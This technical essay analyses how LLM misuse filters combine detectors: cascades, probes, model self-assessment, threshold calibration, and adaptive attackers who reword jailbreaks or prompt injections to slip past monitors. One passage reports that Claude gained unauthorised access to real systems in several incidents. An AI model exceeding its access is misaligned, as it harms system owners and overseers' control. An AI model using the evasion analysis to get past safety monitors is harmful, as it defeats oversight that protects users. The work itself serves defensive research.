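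A cascade also reduces what a provider saves by dropping detectors. Dropping three of the four expensive detectors saves 60 units per input if they run on all traffic, but an average of only 3 if they run on 5% of it. A provider that penalizes running cost c_j when fitting the weights should therefore use q·c_j for a second-stage detector, where q is the share of inputs that reach the second stage.

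### The first stage limits detection

The costly detectors never see an attack that the first stage fails to escalate. If the second stage flags a share D_2 of the attacks it receives, the cascade's detection rate is

D = D_1 × D_2,

which cannot exceed D_1. When the first stage escalates 90% of attacks, four perfect detectors behind it still leave the cascade at 90%. If they flag 90% of what they receive, the cascade catches 81%. A fixed filter has no such limit, because a costly detector with enough weight can flag an attack that the cheap one scores at zero.

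Lowering the first threshold raises both the limit and the cost. The table uses the same costs as before and assumes that the first stage's scores for benign and harmful inputs follow two normal distributions with means three standard deviations apart.

| Share of traffic escalated | Cost per input | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8 | 75% |
| 5% | 5 | 91% |
| 10% | 9 | 96% |
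| 25% | 21 | 99% |

Real detectors can do much worse than these curves because they may miss a whole attack family. The first version of Prompt Guard missed every harmful prompt in Bengali, so if it had been the first stage at the same threshold, none of those prompts would have reached the later detectors.

Correlated misses let more attacks through under a veto, but fewer through a cascade that blocks an attack only if both stages flag it. In such a cascade, two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks let through 19% if their misses are uncorrelated, 14.5% at a correlation of 0.5, and 10% if they miss the same attacks. A detector that works very differently from the rest may therefore be useful under a veto but a poor first stage in a cascade, unless its threshold is low enough that it rarely misses an attack.

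Anthropic had a similar problem when it searched its records for cases of Claude gaining unauthorised access to real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then ran a much wider cascade. A first scan checked 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. This found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

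A provider can estimate how many attacks its first stage misses by running the second-stage detectors on a random sample of the inputs that the first stage did not escalate. This is slow when harmful inputs are rare, because even a large sample contains few missed attacks. If one input in 1,000 is harmful and the first stage misses 10% of attacks, a sample of 100,000 would contain about ten missed attacks. Running all four second-stage detectors on that sample would use 8 million units, as many as the cascade normally uses on 1.6 million inputs.

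### Two-stage filters in production

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, increased computation by about 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic. Cunningham and colleagues compare four later systems. The first is their own version of that design, with separate classifiers for prompts and replies. The second uses a single exchange classifier that reads each reply together with its prompt, so it can catch attacks that look harmless when the prompt or the reply is read alone. The third runs a smaller exchange classifier before a larger one, and the fourth uses a probe as its first stage.

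The last column counts high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Compute, relative to the first | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
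| Two exchange classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The compute formula accounts for much of this saving. In the third system, the small classifier uses a third as much compute as the large one and escalates about 10% of traffic. The total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything. The first stage makes up 77% of that total, so escalating even less would have saved little. Replacing the small classifier with a probe removes nearly all the first-stage compute. The probe escalates 5.5% of traffic, so the total falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of 0.43. This matches the eightfold reduction Cunningham and colleagues report.

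Cascading accounted for only part of the savings. Moving from the single exchange classifier to the two-classifier cascade cut compute by a factor of 5.4, but a newer classifier and a more efficient pipeline alone gave a factor of three, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade itself. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports a compute overhead of about 1% for the whole probe-based system.

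The low-compute first stages did not noticeably weaken the filter. Attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 queries against the newer, probe-based system. At the two-classifier cascade's rate, they would have found 1.7 on average. This difference does not show that the probe-based system is harder to break, but it also gives no sign that the probe made it easier to break.

The way the researchers set the thresholds probably helped. In the two-classifier cascade, they set the first threshold low enough to escalate the vast majority of known attacks from internal testing. They set the second so that the large classifier, used alone, would flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The large classifier runs only on what the first one escalates, so the cascade's false-positive rate on such conversations cannot exceed 0.1%, however low the first threshold is. In the probe-based system,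 fewer than one in 100 escalated exchanges ends in a refusal.

Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds on the probe. The system passes an input if the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold and flags it if the score reaches the upper one. Gemini classifies inputs that score in between. The probe can therefore flag an attack that Gemini would have missed, but an attack that scores at or below the lower threshold still passes.

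On the researchers' weighted error measure, the probe alone scored 2.64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash alone scored 2.04%. A cascade that sent about 8% of inputs to Flash had a lower error than either, and one that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash still had a lower error than Flash alone. Past a certain point, sending more inputs to Flash raised the error. These differences are uncertain because most of the error bars overlap and the researchers compared operating points on the test data.

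The weighted error also doesn't show how much the first stage could miss. On attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, the probe missed 42% at its own threshold and Flash missed 21%. A lower threshold would send some of the probe's misses to Flash, but not the ones the probe scores lowest.

The first stage can screen for sensitive topics instead of attacks. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI first uses a fast classifier to decide whether text is about a sensitive topic, such as biology, and runs a check that takes more compute only if it is. An attacker who hid a request's harmful purpose would also have to hide its topic to avoid the second check. But nearly all of a biologist's ordinary questions would go to the second check too.

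### When detectors share computation

The cost formulas so far assume that each detector does all its own work. If several detectors share a computation costing b, and each adds its own smaller cost a_j, running the set A of them costs

b + Σ_{j∈A} a_j.

Dropping one then saves only a_j. The provider saves b only if it drops them all and doesn't need the shared computation for anything else. Probes are an example, since the protected model computes its activations anyway to write its reply. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimates, ten probes together would need less than 0.05% of the operations of a small separate classifier.

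A full written assessment can be cheap for the same reason. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a method that Anthropic has used since June 2026:

1. Claude answers the user as usual. In doing so it builds up a key–value cache, a store of intermediate results for all the text so far.
2. The system appends a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation's safety. Because of the cache, Claude does not have to process the conversation again.
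3. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence reason.

Zhang and colleagues compared self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 with a stronger prompted classifier. At a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that the classifier marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the classifier, so they don't count harmful conversations that both missed. Self-assessment adds less than 2% extra computation, according to a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026).

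A false-positive rate of 1% would be high for a filter that blocks. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful and self-assessment catches 78% of those, about 7% of its flags are correct. Anthropic instead uses the flags after the fact. According to 凤凰网, the system groups them by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in a day to a safety team. When used to block attacks in real time, self-assessment lowered their success rate only from 79% to 54%.

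Sparse weights save less computation when detectors share it. An L1 penalty on standardised scores penalises a unit of weight equally whether it is on a tenth probe or a separate LLM judge, although dropping the judge saves thousands of times as much computation. A better penalty would treat detectors that share a computation as one group and penalise the group as a whole, as group sparsity does with the several weights of one classifier. The provider could then keep any detector in the group that improves detection on held-out data.

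Such detectors can be worth keeping. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. But a detector should not be given weight just because it takes little compute. Several probes on the same activations may well miss the same attacks, and under a veto each would still add false positives.

Many providers also cannot share computation this way. A company that builds a product on another company's model usually cannot access that model's activations or cache. It has to run separate guard models and judges, so dropping one saves nearly the full cost of running it.

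### Delay, upkeep and recalibration

Delay is a reason to limit which detectors run before the user gets a reply. The smaller Prompt Guard takes about 0.02 seconds, and GPT-5.1 took 4.0 seconds per prompt in the test by Le and colleagues. If the two ran in parallel on all traffic, every user would wait 4.0 seconds. In a cascade that escalates 5% of prompts from Prompt Guard to GPT-5.1, most users would wait 0.02 seconds and the rest 4.02, for an average of about 0.22.

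Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so scientists would probably face the longer waits more often than other users. Self-assessment runs after the reply, so it adds no wait beforehand but cannot stop that reply.

Running a detector on less traffic does not reduce its upkeep. A judge that runs on 5% of inputs needs the same testing and updates as one that runs on all of them. A provider must also retrain its probes whenever it changes the protected model, because the new model's activations will differ.

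More detectors also mean more software that can fail. Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs could work as jailbreaks even when the classifiers were sound. A filter also gives no protection while it is off, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports one such case.

A provider may be able to maintain one general detector instead of several specialised ones. According to *Building Safeguards for Claude*, Anthropic can run several classifiers at once, each for a particular kind of harm. 凤凰网 reports that when Anthropic's researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or fraud from the training data for self-assessment, detection of those harms hardly fell. If that holds for other harms, a provider could detect a new kind without training another classifier.

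Every change to a detector can also shift the combined score and make the old threshold wrong. If each detector changes twice a year, a filter with ten detectors needs up to 20 recalibrations a year, and one with three needs up to six. When the protected model assesses itself, each new version is also a new detector. 凤凰网 reports that in tests on four model sizes, detection at a 1% false-positive rate ranged from about 16% of violations for the smallest model to 96% for the largest.

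Even a new filter may need adjusting soon after launch. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes how Claude Fable 5's safeguards at first downgraded the user for asking "What is protein?" but later allowed a normal answer.

A cascade reduces the compute needed for each recalibration but adds a threshold to maintain. If the first stage escalates 5% of the 2,995 benign examples that a 0.1% limit requires, the compute-heavy second stage scores only about 150 of them. This works only if the provider has already fixed the first threshold, since lowering it later would send more benign inputs to the second stage.

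Changes in traffic can also make the first stage less accurate, even if no detector changes. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on ordinary coding requests and then on similar requests buried in very long prompts, averaging more than 900,000 tokens. One probe's false-positive rate rose from 1.9% to 44%. If that probe were the first stage in the earlier example, with the same threshold, the cascade would use about 36 units per input, well above the fixed filter's 21. Another probe missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of attacks placed in very long prompts. A cascade that relied on it would appear efficient and accurate on short validation prompts, but would fail to escalate most of the long attacks.

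## Why validation results stop holding when attackers adapt

Traffic can also change because of the filter. Once a filter blocks one kind of attack, people who want harmful output have a reason to try another. The detection rate the provider measured on validation data may then be far higher than the actual rate.

### What the i.i.d. assumption requires

Let P be the distribution that labelled inputs (x, y) come from, where y is 1 for harmful inputs and 0 for benign ones. Under the i.i.d. assumption, the validation examples are independent draws from P, and so is every later input. Write θ for the filter's weights and threshold together. The provider wants to know the detection rate

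D(θ) = Pr(S(x) > t | y = 1).

If the assumption holds and the provider finalized the filter before validation, the share of harmful validation examples that the filter flags is an unbiased estimate of this rate. If the filter flags 900 of 1,000 such examples, the 95% margin of error is about two percentage points.

When attackers adapt, the distribution of harmful inputs depends on θ. Traffic then follows

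P_θ = (1 − π_θ) B + π_θ H_θ,

where B is the distribution of benign inputs, H_θ is the distribution of harmful inputs that people send while filter θ is running, and π_θ is the harmful share. The provider collected its validation attacks under an earlier filter, or under none, so they come from a different distribution, H_0.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, split a model's loss after deployment into two parts. For a filter's miss rate, the split is

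miss rate on H_θ = miss rate on H_0 + (miss rate on H_θ − miss rate on H_0).

Validation data measure only the first term. Collecting more attacks from H_0 makes the estimate of that term more precise but gives no information about the term in brackets, which depends on how attackers respond.

### How attackers break the assumption

Attackers move towards inputs the filter misses. Suppose a filter catches 95% of role-play attacks and 10% of attacks in another style. If 90% of the validation attacks are role play and the rest are in the other style, the measured detection rate is 86.5%. If attackers then switch until 90% of attacks are in the other style, the rate falls to 18.5%, even though the filter still catches each style at the same rate as before.

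Published defences have performed much worse once attackers adapted. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original papers. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The effect is similar but smaller for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter called PIGuard stopped every attack from a fixed set, but adaptive attacks got past it 28.0% of the time when the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and 4.6% when it ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) averaged the success rates of the most successful attack against each defence. On one small model, this average rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. That test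 used 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so the increase is more informative than the rates themselves.

Attackers also keep the attempts that got through and discard the rest, so the attacks a filter faces are not independent. If a filter misses 1% of attacks, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Real attackers learn from each attempt, so they may succeed sooner. They can then reuse or share the text that worked, and a filter that always gives the same text the same score will miss it every time.

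Attacks in a validation set can be related to each other, just as benign messages from one conversation are. If a thousand attacks are close variants of ten originals, the margin of error around a 90% detection rate may be closer to 19 percentage points than to 2.

Attacks can come from new families that no earlier sample contained. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, estimated how much this matters by training probes on 18 datasets of attacks and benign text. When training and test examples came from the same datasets, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested the probe on it, the AUC fell to 0.912. At a fixed threshold, the probe caught 99% of the attacks in one left-out dataset and 43% in another. Probes had partly learned to recognise the datasets, and seven standard corrections closed almost none of the gap. Nobody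 had designed these attacks to evade the probes, so an adaptive attacker could lower detection further.

### Strategic classification

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, treat adaptation as a game between a Jury, which classifies, and a Contestant, who wants a favourable result:

1. The Jury publishes a classifier.
2. The Contestant sees the classifier and may change the input, at a cost that depends on the change.
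3. The Jury succeeds if its decision on the changed input matches the true label of the original.

Acceptance is worth 1 to the Contestant and rejection is worth −1, so the Contestant changes an input only if the change turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than 2.

For a filter, suppose an attack starts with combined score s, each unit of reduction in the score costs the attacker c, and getting through is worth V. The attacker will rewrite the attack if c(s − t) is less than V, which means

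s < t + V/c.

With a threshold of 0.5 and V/c = 0.2, attackers can profitably rewrite every attack that starts between 0.5 and 0.7. The filter then catches only attacks that start at 0.7 or above, although an attack scoring 0.6 would count as a catch in validation. To catch every attack that starts above 0.5, the provider would have to lower the threshold to 0.3. The filter would then also flag benign inputs that score between 0.3 and 0.5, which users have no reason to disguise.

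Attackers cannot change everything about a request, because it still has to produce the harmful answer they want. Similarly, Hardt and colleagues point out that a review spammer who removes a link to malware defeats the purpose of the message. They built a classifier that anticipates how spammers will adapt. On spam from a Brazilian social network, it did better than a standard classifier, even when there was little gaming and the cost function was only roughly right.

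They also argue that secrecy is a weak defence, because outsiders can often learn how a classifier works from its decisions. Even if a provider hides the weights, an attacker can still see whether each attempt got through.

The difficulty of finding the best classifier depends on what it costs attackers to change their inputs. If that cost is the new input's value minus the old input's value, or zero when the difference is negative, an efficient algorithm comes close to the best result. For general costs, even approximating the best result is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no polynomial-time method can find even a local optimum unless the complexity classes P and PLS are equal. These hardness results concern large populations with arbitrary costs. A provider choosing among ten detectors could compare its options directly, and its greater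 difficulty is probably not knowing what each kind of change costs an attacker.

### What refitting can reach

The obvious response is to collect new attacks and refit the weights. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study when this works. Their framework covers any case in which a model changes the data it will face, and includes strategic classification. It replaces the fixed distribution with one that depends on the model, written P_θ here, and judges a model by its performative risk,

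PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from P_θ,

where ℓ is the loss on example z = (x, y). A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that appear while it is running, so that refitting leaves it unchanged.

Repeated refitting converges to a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough. The condition is ε < γ/β, where

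- ε limits how far the data can move per unit of change in the weights;
- γ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards around its minimum;
- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights or data change.

Each refit then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.5, five refits leave at most about 3% of the original distance. Perdomo and colleagues show that refitting can fail to converge if any one condition is not met.

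The L1 penalty does not help meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem needs a strongly convex loss, meaning one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. A ridge penalty adds this curvature to a convex loss, but an L1 penalty adds none because it is made of straight pieces. Its corner at zero also breaks the smoothness condition.

Block-or-pass decisions create a further problem, because a small change in the threshold can make many attackers change their inputs at once. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) study a single threshold when some people never adapt and the rest respond perfectly. They found that no stable threshold exists in this case, and refitting alternates between two values forever. If people respond imperfectly, stable thresholds can exist. The result does not carry over directly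 to a filter, because the people who never adapt are a random share of everyone in the model but would mostly be benign users in a filter's traffic.

Sparse selection could cause a similar cycle. The following example is an inference, not an experimental result. Suppose two attack styles, A and B, each have a specialist detector. The provider has a fixed false-positive limit, so running both detectors requires stricter thresholds.

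| Detectors running | Style A caught | Style B caught |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 90% | 5% |
| B only | 5% | 90% |
| Both | 80% | 80% |

Suppose detector A catches 90% of attacks in style A and 5% of those in style B, and detector B does the reverse. If all recent attacks are in style A, the best fit keeps only detector A. Attackers then switch to style B, the next refit keeps only detector B, and attackers switch back. Each time, validation shows 90% detection, but the filter catches only 5% of the attacks that follow. Running both detectors would catch 80% of attacks in either style, but refitting to only the latest attacks always drops one detector. Refitting to equal numbers of old and new attacks would keep both, because either detector alone catches only 47.5% of an even mix.

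Even if repeated refitting converges to a stable model, that model may perform poorly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because data collected while such a model is running cannot show that a different model would do better. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples in which the stable model is arbitrarily worse than the best one. However, Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable model is close to the best one if the data respond only weakly to the model and the loss is well behaved.

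The provider may also never label the attacks that a filter misses. If the filter dropped the only detector that recognises one style of attack, attacks in that style may enter the refitting data as benign conversations. The data would then contain no evidence for restoring the detector.

Retraining has worked well when attacks changed slowly. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated February to December 2023. A detector trained only on the first month missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 95.8% of attacks over the whole period, while a detector retrained every week caught 99.7%. The retrained detector did equally well whether its labels came from people or from the previous week's detector.

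Self-assigned labels worked less well when the detector started with only one week of human labels. With monthly retraining, it caught 95.6% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.3%, compared with 99.8% when humans provided the labels throughout. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it. If attackers did try to evade it, self-labelling could reinforce the detector's mistakes, because each missed attack would be labelled benign in the next round of training.

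Even with weekly retraining, the detector caught only 10% and 14% of the successful attacks from two automated methods that were absent from its training data. A separate monitor, which checks whether a suspicious prompt also gets the model to answer other harmful requests, caught 51% and 79%.

### Why false-positive rates hold up better

Most benign users have no reason to change what they write in response to the filter, so the benign distribution B has no subscript θ in the formula for P_θ. The false-positive rate depends only on B, the weights and the threshold, so a Neyman–Pearson guarantee on that rate can still hold after attackers have changed everything they send. The detection rate has no similar guarantee because it depends on H_θ.

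The share of alarms that are true can still fall sharply. In the earlier example with two attack styles, detection fell from 86.5% to 18.5%. If one input in 1,000 is harmful and the false-positive rate stays at 0.1%, that drop lowers the share of true alarms from 46% to 16%.

Some benign users do react to the filter. A security researcher may reword a blocked question, for example, which would probably lower the false-positive rate slightly. Piet and colleagues note that benign requests also change for reasons unrelated to the filter. A provider therefore has to check its threshold from time to time, even if nobody is trying to evade the filter.

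The larger problem arises when the provider sets the threshold on the wrong benign text. The relevant test, which *Beyond AUROC* (2026) calls calibration transfer, is to set the threshold on one benign collection and measure the false-positive rate on another. Many detectors do badly on this test. At the same threshold, Fomin's probe wrongly flagged 0.4% of a set of general instructions and 17.4% of a collection of business emails. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), a threshold meant to flag 5% of benign prompts flagged 27% to 31% of the safe prompts in another collection.

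Detectors for other kinds of input have the same weakness. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) set thresholds for models that judge pictures with text, targeting a 5% false-positive rate. The actual rate was about 6% on new examples from the same benchmark and 16% to 17% on a different one. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) found a threshold that flagged none of 192 legitimate replies from either of two AI models. On new legitimate tasks, it flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of the other's.

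A provider can largely avoid this problem by setting the threshold on its own benign traffic. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, thresholds set on half of a benign collection flagged close to 5% of the other half. The provider cannot do the same for attacks, because it cannot sample attacks that people will invent only after they encounter the filter.

### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested how a set of safeguards holds up against attackers who know about it, in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*. They protected two open models, Vicuna 7B and the more cautious Llama 2 7B, with seven safeguards:

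- a likelihood filter, which blocks text that the protected model finds improbable;
- a simpler test for unusual strings of characters;
- a guard model with 8 billion parameters;
- a probe on a middle layer of the protected model, and another on an early layer;
- a system prompt that encourages refusal;
- a system that answers several slightly altered copies of a prompt and goes with the majority.

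The attacks were attempts to get answers to 100 harmful requests. The table shows the share of prompts that each safeguard blocked on Vicuna. It omits the last two safeguards because they change how the model answers instead of blocking prompts.

| Safeguard | Plain requests | Requests with one fixed nonsense suffix | Fluent prompts optimised to evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0% | 100% | 0% |
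| Unusual-string test | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Guard model | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Middle-layer probe | 89% | 22% | 0% |
| Early-layer probe | 21% | 0% | 0% |

The likelihood filter stopped every attack of one family and none of another at the same threshold. The middle-layer probe flagged most plain requests, but the optimised prompts scored so much lower that all of them passed. Alotaibi and Ahmed had set the probe's threshold to block 1% of a set of benign general instructions, but it blocked 26% of harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones.

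The guard model provided nearly all of the protection. Without safeguards, the fluent attack got harmful answers on 74% of attempts. The guard model alone reduced this to 3%, the system that alters prompts reduced it to 65%, and each of the other five safeguards left it between 72% and 75%.

The result was different for a second family of attacks, in which an LLM rewrote its own prompts. It tried a median of 24 candidates per request, compared with 720 for the first family, yet got past the guard on 19% of attempts. It succeeded on only 22% with no safeguard, so the guard seems to have given little protection against it. The comparison is not quite fair to the guard, because attacks on each safeguard started from the prompts found against the unprotected model and then searched further.

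The results on Llama 2 show how selection by attackers can distort a block rate. The middle-layer probe blocked the final prompts for about half of the 100 requests, but none of the 52 prompts that the search had found to evade it. The search found no evading prompt for the other 48 requests, and the attack on the unprotected model had succeeded on only one of those.

### Three ways to measure combined failure

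Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities that people often confuse when they ask whether safeguards fail together.

Behaviour-level co-vulnerability means that the same harmful requests, perhaps in different wording, get through two safeguards when an attacker works against each separately. Among the 15 pairs without the guard, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, but two separate runs of the attack on the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62. As in Yang's tests of judges, differences in difficulty explained much of the correlation, here about 71% of the average. The test therefore gives no good evidence that any pair shares a particular blind spot.

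Prompt-level co-failure measures whether two safeguards both let the same prompt through. The formula for joint misses in the section on fixed test sets uses this quantity. The guard blocked 786 of 800 attack prompts. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none at the thresholds used, so their failures matched perfectly. A provider that computed only the correlation between those two might conclude that they detect the same thing, even though neither detected any of the attacks.

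Providers ultimately care about the assembled-stack residual, which is the share of attacks that succeed when the attacker faces all the safeguards at once. With the guard removed, attacks on the other six together succeeded on 57% of attempts. The prediction from combining separate tests was 47%, the share of attempts that got past all six when the attacker faced them one at a time. The best single safeguard of the six let through 65%. With the guard included, only 2% of attempts succeeded, though this was under the first attack family.

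Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the ten-point gap to interactions between the safeguards, but chance in the attacks may explain much of it. The joint-miss formula gives a 67% chance that two attack runs both succeed if each succeeds 74% of the time and their correlation is 0.62, even with no safeguard present. For three of the four pairs in the study, separate tests predicted that attacks would succeed 65% to 67% of the time, but attacks on the actual pair succeeded 72% to 76% of the time. Some attacks in the separate tests may have failed by chance and been counted as stopped by the safeguard. Whether the cause was chance or interaction, the separate tests overestimated the strength of the combination.

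False positives also increased when the safeguards were combined. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60% of the matched harmless prompts were refused by at least one of them. The combined system refused 83%, partly because two of the safeguards change how the model generates its reply. A filter that only adds up scores avoids that kind of interaction, but a provider should still measure the false-positive rate of the complete system.

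The study covers single prompts and two small models from 2023, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems. The differences that matter most here are too large to come from errors in judging the answers, since relabelling the doubtful answers by hand changed attack success by at most about six percentage points for any safeguard.

### What a sparse fit could have kept

The earlier warning about validating only on internet jailbreaks also applies here. Alotaibi and Ahmed did not fit any weights, but we can infer from their figures how much detection a sparse fit could lose. Suppose a provider's validation attacks all carry the nonsense suffix, and its benign examples are the study's matched harmless prompts. The likelihood filter blocks every attack and no benign prompt, so its output matches the labels exactly.

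On standardised scores, the LASSO would give this filter a weight of 1 − λ. The remaining error would be λ times the filter's score, and the average product of that error and the guard's score would be λ times the correlation between the two scores. Because the guard makes some mistakes, that correlation is below 1, so the average product is below λ. The guard therefore meets the earlier condition for a zero weight at any λ between 0 and 1. A penalty on running cost would favour the filter even more, since the guard is a separate model with 8 billion parameters.

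The provider's filter would run only one monitor, with perfect detection and no false positives on the validation data. If attackers then switched to fluent prompts, the filter would catch none of them, while the dropped guard would have blocked 96%.

If the validation data had equal numbers of suffix and fluent attacks, the likelihood filter would catch 50% of them and the guard 97%, so a fit limited to one monitor would probably keep the guard. The guard would be the better choice against both families, but the LLM that rewrites its own prompts would still get past it on about 19% of attempts.

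## Concentrated and evenly spread weights under attack

Attackers can also target the monitors that a filter does run, rewording an attack until the combined score drops below the threshold. How far the score drops depends on the weights. A filter with few active monitors has at least one large weight, so it may be easier to defeat than one that spreads its weight over many monitors.

### The largest fall in the combined score

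If an attacker lowers each detector j's score by d_j, the combined score falls by Σ w_j d_j. The worst case depends on what limits the attacker.

In an across-the-board attack, the attacker can lower every detector's score by up to e. The worst case is to lower them all by e, which makes the combined score fall by

Σ w_j e = e Σ w_j = e.

This is the same for all convex weights, so spreading the weight gives no protection.

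In a budget attack, the reductions can add up to at most e. Each unit spent on detector j lowers the combined score by w_j, so the attacker spends the whole budget on the detector with the largest weight. The fall is

e × max_j w_j,

or less if that detector's score reaches zero before the budget runs out. The largest of m convex weights is at least 1/m, so equal weights give the smallest fall.

The table compares equal weights with the sparse weights from the earlier three-detector fit. Both attackers can lower the three scores by a total of 0.3, but only the budget attacker can choose how to divide the reduction among them.

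| Weights | Across-the-board attack, e = 0.1 | Budget attack, e = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.625, 0, 0.375) | 0.1 | 0.1875 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Whether the attack gets through also depends on how far above the threshold its combined score starts. If all three detectors give it 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, the attacker has to lower the combined score by 0.4, which takes a budget of 0.64 against the sparse weights and 1.2 against the equal ones. If the attacker can instead push the score of any one detector it chooses to zero, the sparse filter's combined score drops to about 0.34 and the attack passes, while the equally weighted filter still gives it 0.6 and flags it.

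With k active monitors, the largest weight is at least 1/k. Going from one monitor to two can therefore reduce the worst fall in a budget attack from e to e/2, but going from five to ten can reduce it only from e/5 to e/10. A few monitors with similar weights provide most of the available protection.

### Which penalty suits which attack

A penalty on the weights can itself be a defence. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, prove this for the linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that fits a weighted sum by minimising the hinge loss. If y is 1 for harmful examples and −1 for benign ones, the hinge loss of an example with scores x is

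max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)),

where w·x is the weighted sum and b is a constant. The loss is zero for examples well on the right side of the threshold and grows steadily for the others.

Xu and colleagues imagine an adversary who can shift the training examples by a total of c, and look for the weights with the lowest loss in the worst case. The argument has three steps:

1. Shifting one example by δ raises its loss by at most the size of w·δ.
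2. If the example is already on the wrong side of the threshold, the right shift raises its loss by that full amount. The adversary can therefore do the most damage by spending the whole budget on one such example.
3. The worst-case loss is then the ordinary loss plus c times the largest w·δ that a shift of size 1 can produce.

That extra term depends only on the weights, so it acts as a penalty on them. The proof requires that no weights separate the two classes perfectly, so some example is always on the wrong side. The form of the penalty depends on how one measures the size of a shift.

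| What the attacker's limit applies to | Matching penalty | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The largest change to any one score | L1: sum of absolute weights | Sets some to zero |
| The root of the summed squared changes | L2: root of the summed squared weights | Shrinks them, rarely to zero |
| The total change across scores | L∞: largest absolute weight | Evens them out |

The L1 penalty therefore matches the across-the-board attack, because the penalty and the attack's effect on the combined score both depend only on the sum of the weights. When the weights are nonnegative and must sum to one, the penalty is constant and the attack lowers every combined score equally. If the weights need not sum to one, the L1 penalty can reduce the loss that the attack causes, and the zero weights it produces are not a weakness against this attack.

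Later theoretical work supports this. In simulations where attackers could change every input feature by a limited amount, *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) found that an L1 penalty beat an L2 penalty when attacks were strong and data were scarce. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) gives error bounds for the case where only k of d features matter and each input has only k non-zero features. An attack of strength ε adds a term proportional to εk under an L1 limit and to ε√(kd) under an L2 limit. With k = 2, εk is 2ε for any number of features, while ε√(kd) is about 141ε for 10,000 features and 4.5ε for ten. The advantage of L1 would therefore be much smaller for a pool of ten detectors.

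Results for neural networks are mixed. According to *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025), an L1 penalty can make up for the robustness a network loses when training pushes whole groups of its weights towards zero. The penalty did not help networks trained towards low-rank weight matrices.

The penalty that matches a budget attack is the largest weight, and penalizing it works against sparsity. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) proposes an "octagonal" penalty that mixes L1 with L∞, which lets the designer trade some sparsity for security. On the simplex, the L1 part would be constant, so the penalty would only even out the weights.

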